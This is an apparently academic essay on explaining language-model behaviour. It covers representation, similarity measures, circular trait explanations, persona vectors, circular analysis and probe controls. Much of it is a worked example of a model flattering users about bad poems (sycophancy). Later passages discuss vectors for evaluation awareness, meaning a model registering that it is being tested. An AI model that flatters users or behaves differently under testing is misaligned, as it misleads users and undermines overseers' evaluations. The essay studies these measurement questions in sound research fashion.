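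He made up the relation between the teapot and the Moon, whereas colours do resemble one another to different degrees. But appealing to this difference requires a fact about the world and a reason for thinking that the network's distances track that fact and no other, and neither comes from the relations among the patterns. Even then, if red and green really are equally far from yellow, one can still swap them.

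### Causes, uses and training

One way to fix the labels is by what causes each pattern. The pattern for red stands for red because red things produce it, and an experimenter can check this by showing the network red cards, without interpreting any pattern. According to Fodor and Lepore, Churchland came to rely on such causes for the dimensions of his spaces. They ask why he does not rely on them for concepts too. If red things give the redness dimension its content, dogs could give the concept of a dog its content directly, and the concept's position in the space would no longer matter.

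A pattern's position relative to other patterns may still help explain behaviour, even if it does not fix what the pattern means. A network that has learned to reject red berries will probably reject orange ones more readily than blue ones if its pattern for orange is closer to its pattern for red than its pattern for blue is. A pattern's causes would then determine what it is about, and its distances from other patterns would explain which other things the network treats in the same way.

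Defining a pattern's meaning by its causes alone leaves too little room for mistakes. Suppose a network mistakes a persimmon for a tomato. Persimmons are then among the causes of its tomato pattern, so if the pattern means whatever causes it, it means "tomato or persimmon" and the network made no mistake. Language models raise a further difficulty. When a model reads about a red door, the immediate cause of its activations is the word "red", and there may be no red surface nearby.

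What a pattern means might also depend on how the network uses it. Suppose the first network controls a car that brakes whenever the first hidden unit is below 3. That unit's value is 1 for red, 4 for yellow and 7 for green, so the car brakes only at red. Someone who swaps the labels for red and green must now claim that the car brakes at green lights and drives through red ones, which observation shows is false. The network's use of the patterns therefore distinguishes red from green, which the distances between patterns could not do, but only because the car's behaviour is itself connected to real traffic lights. Some philosophers go further and hold that a pattern's content depends on the success of the actions it guides.

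A pattern's use depends on the rest of the system. Fodor and Lepore imagine a group of neurons whose activity makes an animal flee. In a larger brain, the same activity might do something else or nothing, even if the connections within the group stayed the same. So an analyst who has established a pattern's use in one model cannot assume that a similar pattern has the same use in a larger one.

The network's training history can help explain mistakes. On this view, the tomato pattern stands for tomatoes because training changed the weights until tomatoes produced it and the network gave the right answer. If a persimmon later produces it, the network has made an error, since training did not shape the pattern for persimmons. But this history can also fail to settle what a pattern represents. Training a language model on text rewards it for predicting the word "red" where it is likely to occur.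 A pattern that helps with this might represent the colour of the door, the likelihood of the word or both, and the record of weight changes would be the same in each case.

### Categories made in acting

Everyone discussed so far has assumed that the world contains colours and tomatoes for a network to represent. Constructivists think that a system makes its categories through its own activity rather than finding them ready-made. In *Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Pichat (2024) applies this view to the arithmetic inside a network layer.

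Pichat borrows two terms from Gérard Vergnaud's theory of how people form concepts. A concept-in-action is a distinction that someone draws because it helps with a task, and Pichat treats each dimension of a layer's input as one. A theorem-in-action is a working assumption about how such distinctions combine. In a network, the weights leading into a unit play that role. The unit's sum then serves as a new dimension for the next layer, so the categories become more abstract from layer to layer. Which categories arise depends on the data, the architecture and the training procedure, and some may not match any human concept.

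This last allowance makes the account hard to test. Pichat gives every dimension a category of its own, but real units often respond to unrelated things. If such a mixture counts as an alien category, then every unit has a category whatever it responds to, and saying so adds nothing to a list of its weights and responses.

Pichat also takes from the biologist Francisco Varela the idea that a system and the world shape each other. This circularity is a strength when the idea is used to describe causes. A shop's recommendation system affects what customers buy, and their purchases become its new training data, so an account that covered only the customers' influence on the system would be incomplete. Like the anxious man's bad nights, this is a loop of causes and not of definitions. The idea fits ordinary training on a fixed set of photographs less well, because the network does not change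 the photographs.

The circularity becomes a fault when it enters the definition of the categories. A concept-in-action is, by definition, a distinction that makes the activity effective. Explaining a network's success at sorting colours by saying that it has acquired concepts-in-action therefore amounts to saying that it succeeds because it has whatever makes it succeed. To avoid this, a researcher would have to identify the distinction independently of the network's success, for example by finding a pattern that separates red from green and predicting which cards the network will confuse without it. Pichat proposes no such test, and the paper is a conceptual analysis without experiments.

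Even if a network draws its own distinctions, as constructivism holds, training will eliminate those that produce wrong answers. Laakso and Cottrell's networks developed similar distances between patterns despite having different random initial weights and numbers of units, which would be surprising if each network's categories depended only on the network itself. The result is consistent with Pichat's account, in which data and feedback help shape a network's categories, because the networks that agreed most closely shared both.

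### How alike different models are

Agreement between networks would be better evidence of structure in the world if the networks had not been given the same labels. Testing for such agreement requires a way to compare systems built from different parts. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they compare a model with a brain, because the model's units do not correspond in any obvious way to the channels of a brain recording. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) dealt with it much as Laakso and Cottrell had, by measuring how similar each system's responses are to each pair of stimuli and then comparing those measurements across systems.

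There are now many such measures. According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, linear centred kernel alignment has become the usual choice in machine learning, but researchers still have not settled what it means for two neural systems to be alike. The choice of measure can change the result. The triangle with sides of 6, 5 and 5 and the straight line with distances of 2, 1 and 1 are identical by correlation but differ on any measure that requires the distances to be in proportion. A claim that two language models share the same relations is therefore incomplete unless it includes the measure and the texts used to compare them.

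The choice of stimuli can also mislead. Studies comparing vision in primates with artificial networks have reached contradictory conclusions, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistaken inferences about how the systems work could be responsible. The coloured cards show one way this could happen. Suppose the red card is round, the green one square and the yellow one triangular. One network responds only to colour and another only to shape, but the shapes happen to lie as far apart in the second network as the colours do in the first. The correlation is 1, although the networks respond to different features. A red square would reveal the difference, because the first network would place it with the red card and the second with the green one.

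Two language models may arrange colour words alike because both have learned how colours are related, or merely because their training texts share many sentences. Comparing models whose training texts overlap as little as possible would help to separate these explanations.

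## Explaining behaviour by a trait that the behaviour defines

In the mock examination that ends Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate doctor says in Latin that opium brings sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means the power to bring sleep. The examiners still applaud his answer and admit him to the profession.

The candidate's answer has some content, because it puts the cause in the opium, and he could have been wrong about that. Someone who takes opium might fall asleep because he is exhausted, or because he expects the drug to work. But the candidate does not say what in the opium causes sleep. Chemists did so early in the nineteenth century, when they isolated morphine. They could recognise morphine by its chemical properties without giving it to anyone, so it is informative to learn that opium brings sleep because it contains morphine.

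Explanations of a language model's behaviour can be as empty as the candidate's. Suppose testers hold 100 conversations in which a user shows a model a bad poem, and the model flatters the user in 80 of them. When someone asks why, the testers say that the model is sycophantic, the engineers' usual word for a model that tells users what they want to hear. They could mean any of four things.

### Four claims about a flattering model

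They may mean only that the model flattered the user in most of the conversations. That is true, but it can't explain the 80 flattering replies because it only summarises them.

The testers may also mean that the model will go on flattering people. If later conversations resemble the first 100, a standard calculation puts the long-run rate of flattery between about 71 and 87 per cent. A bolder forecast would cover new kinds of case, such as overpraising business plans or giving up a correct answer in arithmetic when the user objects. If the model then overpraised only 15 business plans out of 100, that forecast would be wrong. A forecast therefore goes further than a summary and is more useful to a company that wants to use the model. But a good forecast need not mention a cause, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without producing it.

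The testers may mean that some state inside the model causes the flattery. Like the candidate's answer, this locates the cause without describing it. It could also be false, because the company that runs the model may have added a hidden instruction to encourage beginners, in which case most other models might have flattered the users just as often. The testers can check by removing the instruction or by giving the same conversations to a second model. If the second model flatters in only 10 of them, something about the first model accounts for the difference, though it need not be a single state. One state might lead the model to praise beginners, while another keeps it from criticising anyone who sounds upset.

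Finally, the testers may have identified the state by other means, for example as a certain pattern of activation, as researchers do when they build trait vectors. They may well have found the pattern by studying flattering replies, just as the chemists who isolated morphine were looking for whatever made opium work. But they can now check whether the pattern is present in a new conversation without waiting to see whether the model flatters. They can then test whether the pattern and the flattery occur together, and whether changing the pattern changes the flattery.

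The word "sycophantic" fits all four claims, so a researcher who has only counted flattering replies can easily talk as if they had found the cause of those replies.

### Whether personality traits explain anything

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether they make this mistake with people. The five-factor model, the leading theory of personality traits, describes people by their neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Researchers arrived at these five largely by working out which descriptions tend to fit the same people. For instance, talkative people are usually also sociable, and extraversion covers both. A psychologist who says that Ann talks a lot because she is an extravert may therefore be citing Ann's talkativeness as its own cause.

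Simon Boag (2011), in *Explanation in personality psychology*, accuses trait theorists of explaining behaviour by traits that the behaviour defines. His example of such a circular explanation is the claim that one factory makes more goods than another because it is more productive. Boag borrows the psychologist J. R. Maze's phrase "verbal magic" to describe how this usually happens. People name a kind of event, forget that the name only describes it, and later cite the name as a cause. Medieval philosophers did the same when they explained the heartbeat by a "pulsific faculty".

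According to Boag, an explanation avoids this circle only if the cause can be described by properties it has in itself, without mentioning its effect. The molecular structure of a glass meets this condition, because a physicist can describe it whether or not the glass ever breaks. Fragility does not, because "fragile" means only that the glass will break if something hits it hard enough.

McCrae and Costa (1995), in *Trait explanations in personality psychology*, had already defended traits against this kind of objection. As Boag reports, they agree that a summary of behaviour cannot explain it, but they use "trait" to mean an underlying tendency that produces the behaviour. In their model, a trait affects actions indirectly. The trait and a person's surroundings shape her habits, attitudes and skills, which combine with the situation to produce what she does. McCrae and Costa don't equate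 traits with biological mechanisms, since different mechanisms might underlie the same trait, and even Martians with an entirely different nervous system could have it. They consider a trait explanation useful when it has "surplus meaning", that is, when it supports conclusions beyond the observed data, as when someone who knows that Ann is an extravert predicts things about her that nobody has yet seen.

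Boag replies that a tendency to talk is still a tendency *to talk*, so the effect is part of its definition. Predicting one kind of behaviour from several others does not identify what produces any of them. He also objects that, on McCrae and Costa's account, we could detect a trait only through the behaviour and experience that it should explain. He would accept traits as causes if someone identified them with, say, properties of the nervous system, and cites Hans Eysenck's biological theory of personality as the best-known attempt.

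Boag is right that a successful forecast does not identify a cause, but researchers may posit a cause before they have separate evidence for it. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and his only evidence was irregularities in Uranus's orbit. His reasoning was not circular, because he also calculated where the planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that place. A trait theorist who says only that something in Ann makes her talkative has not said where to look for it, and neither have the testers if they say only that something in the model makes it flatter people.

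There may also be no sycophancy inside the model to find. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* compares calling a person neurotic with calling the weather brisk. "Brisk" describes how the weather feels to someone out in it, and meteorologists would not look for briskness among the causes of a cold wind. In the same way, "sycophantic" might describe how the 80 replies seem to a reader, even if they have nothing in common inside the model.

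### Whether a disposition can cause what defines it

Philosophers have a more general version of the dispute, about dispositions such as the fragility of glass. *Three theses about dispositions* (Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, 1982) argues that every disposition has a causal basis, is distinct from that basis, and causes nothing. The basis of a glass's fragility is the way its molecules hold together. The fragility must be something else, because a dry biscuit is also fragile but has a different structure. When a glass falls and breaks, its structure and the impact are enough to cause the break, so the fragility does not cause it.

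If psychological properties are like fragility, they don't cause anything either. According to functionalism, a widely held view in the philosophy of mind, a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role, meaning what typically causes it and what it causes in turn. In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, Ned Block defines a second-order property as the property of having some other property that has certain effects. He calls that other property its realizer. On this account, a sycophantic model is one with some inner state that makes it flatter people, and the realizer is whichever state that is. Two models could both be sycophantic but have different realizers, just as the glass and the biscuit are fragile for different reasons.

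In *Can the mind change the world?* (1990), Block uses the example of a bullfighter's cape to examine whether second-order properties cause anything. Suppose, as people used to think, that the cape's red colour angers the bull. The cape is then also provocative, which means that it has some property that angers the bull. The bull reacts to the colour, not to the cape's provocativeness, although an animal-welfare society may well react to the provocativeness. So second-order properties can have effects, typically when someone recognises them, but apparently not the effects that define them. Similarly, if a user discovers that a model is sycophantic and stops trusting its praise, the sycophancy is part of the reason for the distrust, but it would still not be the cause of the flattery.

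Frank Jackson was one of the three who had argued that dispositions cause nothing, but he and Philip Pettit later argued that dispositions can still explain things. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the flask cracks. The immediate cause is that particular molecules hit the glass hard enough to break it. The boiling only ensured that some molecules or other would hit the glass that hard. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that cites the boiling a program explanation, because the boiling guarantees a suitable cause much as a computer program guarantees that the machine will go through suitable electrical states. The explanation also shows that the flask would have cracked even if those particular molecules had missed, which a list of the molecules would leave out.

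This defence works well for explanations by boiling, but much less well for the dormitive virtue. We can measure the temperature of water without cracking a flask, and boiling has many other effects. People had to discover that boiling water cracks sealed flasks, whereas something with a dormitive virtue tends to bring sleep by definition. We still learn from citing the virtue that some property of opium is responsible, which the candidate got right, but we learn nothing more.

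How much sycophancy explains about the flattering model depends on which behaviour the testers want to explain. If they define sycophancy as having some state that leads to praise for bad poems, they learn little by citing it to explain that praise. They learn more if they find that models with this property also give up correct answers in arithmetic, because the definition does not mention arithmetic. They would still want to know whether the same state causes both.

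### Flattery and the reasons for it

So far, any state that produces the right behaviour has counted as the trait. Iskra Fileva, in *Two Senses of "Why"*, argues that producing the behaviour is not enough. A man who gives his supervisor a birthday card may be kind or obsequious, depending on his reasons. Fileva criticises the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that to call someone vain is only to say what he would do, such as take any opportunity to win admiration and envy. A man who feels worthless, or one whose brain a neuroscientist is secretly controlling, might do the same things without acting from vanity. A trait can also exist without the behaviour, as in a secret racist who never says or does anything racist.

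Fileva also argues that citing a trait usually makes sense only if the person acted for a reason. A sleepwalker who rummages through his wife's files is not acting out of curiosity. Someone who washes her hands twenty times a day because of a compulsion is not doing it out of cleanliness, even if she is proud of being clean.

The 80 flattering replies raise a similar problem. The model might have praised the poems because it is bad at judging poetry and thought they were good. The same words would then be mistaken praise rather than flattery. The testers could ask it to assess each poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as the work of a stranger whom the user dislikes. If it praises the poem only in the first case, poor judgement cannot be the whole explanation. Further tests could separate other motives, if a language model has motives. Whether it does depends on what counts as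 a belief or desire, which is disputed.

*Resurrecting the explanatory status of traits* (2015) accepts that a trait explains nothing if psychologists define and measure it by the same regularities they use it to explain. It holds that citing a trait avoids this circularity by giving the person's reasons. Citing the trait then explains an action by showing how the action fits a coherent pattern that makes sense for a rational being. But an action can fit several patterns. The birthday card fits a history of kindness and a history of seeking favour equally well, and someone who knows both histories still has to find out which reason moved the man on this occasion. The same difficulty arose with Alice, who had two good reasons for going to her office.

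Another way of using reasons is to identify a trait with a cluster of dispositions to form certain beliefs and desires. The philosopher Christian Miller takes this view, according to *Against Reductivist Character Realism*. He grants that it is not very enlightening to explain Jones's compassionate acts by saying that Jones is compassionate. On his view, an aggressive woman called Krista might tend to believe that force gets people to do what one wants and that it is all right to fight someone who teases her. These beliefs could also show elsewhere, such as in the advice she gives her brother, so a psychologist could look for them without counting her fights.

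*Against Reductivist Character Realism* objects that theories of this kind must either become circular or conflict with common-sense judgements about character. Circularity could return if a theory defines the cluster for compassion as the beliefs and desires that lead to compassionate acts, because citing the cluster then adds little to an explanation of those acts. The theory avoids this problem if one first lists the beliefs and desires and then checks whether people who have them behave compassionately.

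### Tendencies that sustain each other

Miller, like McCrae and Costa, looks for something underlying the behaviour, but there may be no such thing. Cramer, Borsboom and colleagues (2012) proposed that the tendencies grouped under a trait go together because they cause one another. A woman who likes people goes to more parties, where she makes friends who invite her to more parties. She would count as an extravert even if no single inner state caused her liking for people, her party-going and her friendships.

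Part of their case was statistical. In the usual model of personality, a few hidden variables, one for each trait, produce the correlations among people's questionnaire answers. The simple form of this model fits the data poorly, which they took as a sign that the hidden variables don't explain the correlations. A blog post, *The misguided attack of a meta psychometrician* (2019), objects that one badly fitting model does not prove that the five traits don't exist. The objection is fair, because the hidden variables might be real and the model wrong about something else.

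An intervention gives a better test. Flu causes both a fever and a cough, so a drug that lowers the fever doesn't change the cough. But if poor sleep leaves a man too tired to exercise, and not exercising makes his sleep worse, getting him to exercise should also improve his sleep. The testers could do something similar with the flattering model. Suppose it praises a poem, and the user then asks whether to send the poem to a publisher. The model reads its earlier praise before it answers, so the testers could replace that praise with honest criticism. If the model then advises against sending the poem, its first flattering reply helped to cause the second. If it still recommends sending the poem, something else is causing the flattery.

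Tendencies that sustain each other form a loop of causes, as when anxiety disturbs a man's sleep and the bad nights make him more anxious. In *Personality Dynamics, Motivation, and the Logic of Explanation* (2018), Boag credits theories that describe personality as a process with avoiding many of the problems he had found in trait theories.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, looked for loops of symptoms in twelve language models. Borsboom, who worked on the study, had earlier proposed that a mental disorder is a set of symptoms that keep each other going. For example, a person's guilt may lower her mood, and her low mood may make her hopeless, which increases her guilt. Lee and colleagues chose six symptoms of depression, such as low self-esteem, and six of mania, such as grandiosity. For each symptom, they trained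 a detector on sentences that did or didn't express it. The training also gave them a direction for that symptom in the model's activation space.

The experimenters then had each model answer the same 30 questions about the symptoms 50 times. For each question, the model saw the other 29 questions with its answers from the previous round, but not its previous answer to the question itself. In the first 25 rounds only, the experimenters strengthened one symptom by adding its direction to the model's activations. The other symptoms of the same disorder became more active too, and many stayed active after the experimenters stopped. Symptoms of depression mostly activated one another, as did symptoms of mania. The effect was stronger in larger models.

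The symptoms did sustain one another in this task, but they did so through the text as well as the network. After round 25, each model was still reading 29 gloomy answers before writing the next one. A model that only kept its answers consistent would also have stayed gloomy, and the symptoms might have spread in groups because human writers often mention guilt and hopelessness together. Lee and colleagues argue that such explanations are either compatible with their own or fit the data less well. Replacing the 29 answers with neutral ones after round 25 would show how much of the persistence depends on the text.

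Lee and colleagues avoid circular explanation because they identified each symptom from labelled sentences, then measured its effects on separate behaviour. This behaviour was the decisions a model made in a resource game and in conversations with another model that asked for help. Strengthening a symptom generally changed related decisions in a predictable direction.

### What questionnaires predict

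Many researchers have given models personality questionnaires, which is much easier than searching their activations. The resulting scores are meaningful only if they have construct validity, the psychologists' term for evidence that supports a particular interpretation of a score. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns of "measurement phantoms", statistical regularities that researchers mistake for psychological ones. One study that Lin reviews found that a model agreed both that it was an extrovert and that it was an introvert. In another, many of a model's moral preferences reversed when the experimenters relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

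Lin also cites a stricter requirement from Borsboom and colleagues (2004). A test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. A thermometer meets this requirement because heat makes the liquid in it expand. A model that ticks "I worry about the future" might do so because similar sentences were common in its training text, in which case the score would be the same whether or not the model had anything like anxiety. Consistent answers don't rule this out, since a model could have learned from text how an anxious person would answer the whole questionnaire.

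We can test whether a score predicts behaviour even if we don't know what causes the score. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve chat models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a questionnaire on the five personality traits and another on self-regulation. The models then did five tasks that psychologists have linked to these traits in people, which measured risk-taking, social bias, two aspects of honesty, and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma alone, then was given the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, and the experimenters recorded whether it switched to the user's side.

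Only about 24 per cent of the links between a questionnaire score and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent were in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better. Qwen3-235B, with 82 per cent of the links in the expected direction, was the only model that clearly beat chance.

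Han and colleagues also told the models to adopt an agreeable personality, and measured the effect by how well a model's scores predicted whether it had received this instruction. A rise of one standard deviation in the questionnaire's agreeableness score multiplied the odds that it had by about 50. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by about 1.03, which is almost no change. So a model that describes itself as much more agreeable does not necessarily give way to users more often.

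These results count against using human questionnaires to predict what a model will do, but they don't show that models have no stable tendencies. More of the links between scores and tasks reached the usual level of significance than the 5 per cent or so expected by chance, so the scores may contain some information about behaviour, even if the links differ from those found in people. Changing one's mind about a moral dilemma is also only one form of sycophancy, and a model that doesn't do this could still praise every poem regardless of quality.

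### Traits taken from records of what agents do

One could instead start from behaviour and ask which tendencies carry over from one kind of task to another. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, did this with agents, language models that carry out a task in steps, usually with tools such as a search engine or a command line. They collected 345,667 records of agents at work and sampled 27,803 of them, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task. Another language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning or checking a result, and a standard dictionary program counted words of different types. This gave 318 measures for each record. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the estimated effects of the task and of the software that connects a model to its tools, and then applied three tests.

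| Test | Minimum | Measures left |
|---|---|---|
| Do two random halves of a model's records on one task agree? | Reliability of 0.7 | 179 |
| Do differences between models on one task recur on others? | Average correlation of 0.3 | 118 |
| How much of the remaining variation lies between models? | 10 per cent | 79 |

The middle test comes closest to testing whether a measure predicts behaviour in new kinds of case. A measure fails it if the models that score high in software engineering are no more likely than others to score high in, say, research. More than half of the original measures had dropped out by this point. The minimum values for passing are also low. A correlation of 0.3 means that a model's score on one task accounts for 9 per cent of the variation between models on another, and a measure could pass the last test even if 90 per cent of the remaining variation lay between different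 runs of the same model.

The 79 remaining measures fell into six groups, which Zhao and colleagues named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Planful models state what they will do next at almost every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were among the most planful, and GPT-5.1 was the least. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis twelve times, leaving out one kind of task each time, to check that the groups did not depend on any single kind. The absolutist group, which is based on words such as "never" and "always", was the least stable.

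The groups correlated only weakly with the models' self-reports on questionnaires. The correlations between the six groups and the five personality traits averaged 0.11 in size, whereas people's self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at about 0.30. Extraversion and the energetic group, which should have matched, correlated at only 0.07. The significance levels that Zhao and colleagues report imply that they compared about 65 models. With that many models, unrelated measures would produce correlations averaging about 0.10 in size, so 0.11 is close to chance. But the sample is also too small for the 0.07 to rule out a true correlation of 0.30 between extraversion and the energetic group.

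The names of the groups can mislead in the same way as the candidate's Latin. "Responsible" models are those that often write "we", "you", "please" and "thanks". Someone who read that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most responsible model might expect it to be careful with other people's files, but a count of these words is no evidence of that. Nor does calling a model responsible explain why it thanks its users, because thanking them is part of how the label is defined.

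More planful models did succeed at more of their tasks, with a correlation of 0.38, and the definition of the planful group does not include task success. Zhao and colleagues conclude that planning directly helps. But newer models were also more planful, with a correlation of 0.42, and they may succeed more often for other reasons. One could test whether planning helps by giving the same model the same tasks with and without an instruction to state its next step.

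## Building a trait vector and testing it on new data

Testers who say that an inner state makes a model flatter people need a way to recognise that state before any flattery happens. A trait vector might give them one. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed the best-known method of building such vectors, which they call persona vectors. *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary published by Anthropic, describes tests on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tests mainly concerned evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts).

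### From a description to a vector

The researchers supply only a trait's name and description. A language model uses these to write pairs of opposed instructions, one telling the model under study to show the trait and the other telling it not to. It also writes questions that can be answered with or without showing the trait. For evil, one question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet containing a lot of cash. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Another language model, the judge, scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep only the answers that followed the instruction.

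In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied the method to other models, using five pairs of instructions and 20 questions for each trait. Their judge also scored the coherence of answers, because a model early in training may write gibberish regardless of the instruction.

For each answer, the researchers average the activation vectors of one layer over all the words the model wrote. If h(x) is this average for an answer x, D⁺ the set of answers that show the trait and D⁻ the set of answers that don't, the trait vector v is

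v = (mean of h(x) over D⁺) − (mean of h(x) over D⁻).

Two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose the model gave three flattering and three honest answers.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 6, 8, 7 | 5, 3, 7 |
| Their mean | 7 | 5 |
| Honest answers | 2, 4, 3 | 3, 0, 3 |
| Their mean | 3 | 2 |
| Trait vector | 4 | 3 |

The vector (4, 3) has a length of 5, the square root of 16 + 9. To score a new answer, one multiplies its two values by 4 and 3, adds the products and divides by 5. The flattering answers average 8.6 on this scale and the honest ones 3.6. A new answer at (5, 5) scores 7, which is closer to the flattering average, and one at (3, 1) scores 3. To steer the model, one adds a multiple of the vector to its activations as it writes. Adding half the vector moves (3, 1) to (5, 2.5) and raises its score from 3 to 5.5.

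The subtraction preserves every average difference between the two sets of answers, including those unrelated to flattery. Suppose the flattering answers also contained more exclamation marks, and the second unit responds only to those. A harsh review full of exclamation marks might then give (3, 8) and score 7.2, higher than the flattering answer at (5, 5).

### Where one description or model does two jobs

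Most of the ingredients of a trait vector turn up again when researchers test it.

| Step | What the test shares with it |
|---|---|
| Researchers describe the trait | The judge scores the test answers by the same description |
| A language model writes instructions and questions | The same kind of model often writes the test questions |
| The model under study answers | It also gives the test answers, as it should |
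| A judge model scores the answers, and researchers discard some | The same judge usually scores the test answers |
| Researchers subtract one mean from the other | Nothing, since this is only arithmetic |

Researchers can hardly avoid using the same description to build a sycophancy vector and to test it, because "sycophancy" has to mean the same thing in both steps. But a bad description can pass every test. Suppose it defines a sycophantic model as one that praises the user's work warmly. The judge will give high scores to warm praise even for a good poem, so the vector will capture warmth. Steering with it will make the model warmer, and the judge will score the model as more sycophantic, which will seem to confirm the vector. Researchers could detect this error by steering the model while it assesses poems of known quality and checking whether it still tells good ones from bad.

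Sharing a judge is easier to avoid and can do more harm. If a judge mistakes long answers for sycophantic ones, it will put too many long answers into D⁺, and the vector will point partly towards length. Steering then makes the answers longer, and the judge scores them as more sycophantic. A second judge without this bias would find a smaller effect.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

Using the same data to choose a direction and to test it makes an analysis circular, even if a perfect judge labels the data. Suppose someone labels ten texts "flattering" or "honest" by tossing a coin, tries 1,000 random directions in a network's activation space, and keeps the one that sorts the texts best. If each direction is as likely to be right as wrong about each text, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. There is a 62 per cent chance that at least one of the 1,000 directions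 does so, and at least one will almost certainly get nine or more. On 100 new texts with coin-toss labels, the chosen direction will probably get between 40 and 60 right, because the labels are unrelated to the texts.

A larger sample makes the error smaller. If the person had used 1,000 texts instead of ten, the best of the 1,000 directions would typically have sorted only about 55 per cent of the texts correctly.

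Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how easily this happens in brain research. Volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) whose activity differed between conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the volunteer's task with over 90 per cent accuracy, and it did equally well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers.

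The voxels had been chosen using both the odd and the even runs, so separating those runs did not make the test fair. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose the voxels from independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to the 50 per cent expected by chance. On the real scans, the classifier could no longer identify the task, so its earlier success was an artefact of the circular analysis. It still identified the kind of object about 75 per cent of the time, a real effect but a smaller one than the circular analysis had suggested.

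They also examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of them. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since some of the distortions may have been small or irrelevant to those claims.

The same problem arises when someone subtracts one mean from another instead of searching through random directions. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and someone draws a random value from a bell curve for each unit for each of 20 texts, then labels ten of the texts "flattering" at random. Along the trait vector, the two groups lie about 14 standard deviations apart and don't overlap. Each text contributed a tenth of its group's mean, so it slightly influenced the vector at every unit, and these small effects add up over 1,000 units. New texts didn't contribute to the vector, so their scores show no difference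 between the two labels.

Answers used to build a vector can't also provide evidence that it works. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested theirs on 20 questions they had not used to build it. Researchers also have to choose a layer and a steering strength. If they choose whichever gives the best result on the test questions, those questions are no longer an independent test. Moskvoretskii and colleagues reduced this risk by considering only two layers, which earlier work had suggested.

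### Controls with random labels

Testing on new texts does not catch every mistake, because the new texts may share irrelevant features with the old ones. New sentences, for instance, consist mostly of words that appeared in the old ones. By 2019, probes could identify a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model, with about 97 per cent accuracy. But they could have achieved most of that accuracy by memorising each word's usual part of speech, such as "noun" for "dog".

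Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could achieve by memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same list of 45 parts of speech and trained the probes again on these tags. Since the random tags had no connection with grammar, a probe could learn them only word by word. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and its accuracy on the random tags the probe's selectivity.

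| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum of the activations) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech. But the second could learn nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer.

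*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using control tasks as the baseline. A control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best way to solve the control task is therefore pure memorisation, so the control task doesn't closely resemble the real one.

Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard baseline for probes in 2026, and researchers now design the random labels to test for shortcuts that a particular probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a vector's position.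 One control therefore gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they detected something besides position.

For vectors made by subtracting means, the wording of the prompts is a bigger worry than memorisation. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied vectors for evaluation awareness, which are supposed to show whether a model registers that it is being tested. Researchers build these vectors by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël kept the tasks the same and combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use. Vectors from the same wording but different tasks were practically identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while vectors from different wordings had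 a cosine of only 0.37. Among four Qwen models, 21 of the 36 combinations gave larger models higher scores overall, and the other 15 gave them lower scores.

Noël also ran a control that randomly chose which prompt in each pair to subtract from the other. The resulting vectors contained no information about testing, but their scores were 70 to 116 per cent of those another study had published for the same models. One reason is that the usual score is the best result from any layer, so chance can raise it. The two kinds of text used for scoring also differed in style, and a simple count of their words could distinguish them almost perfectly.

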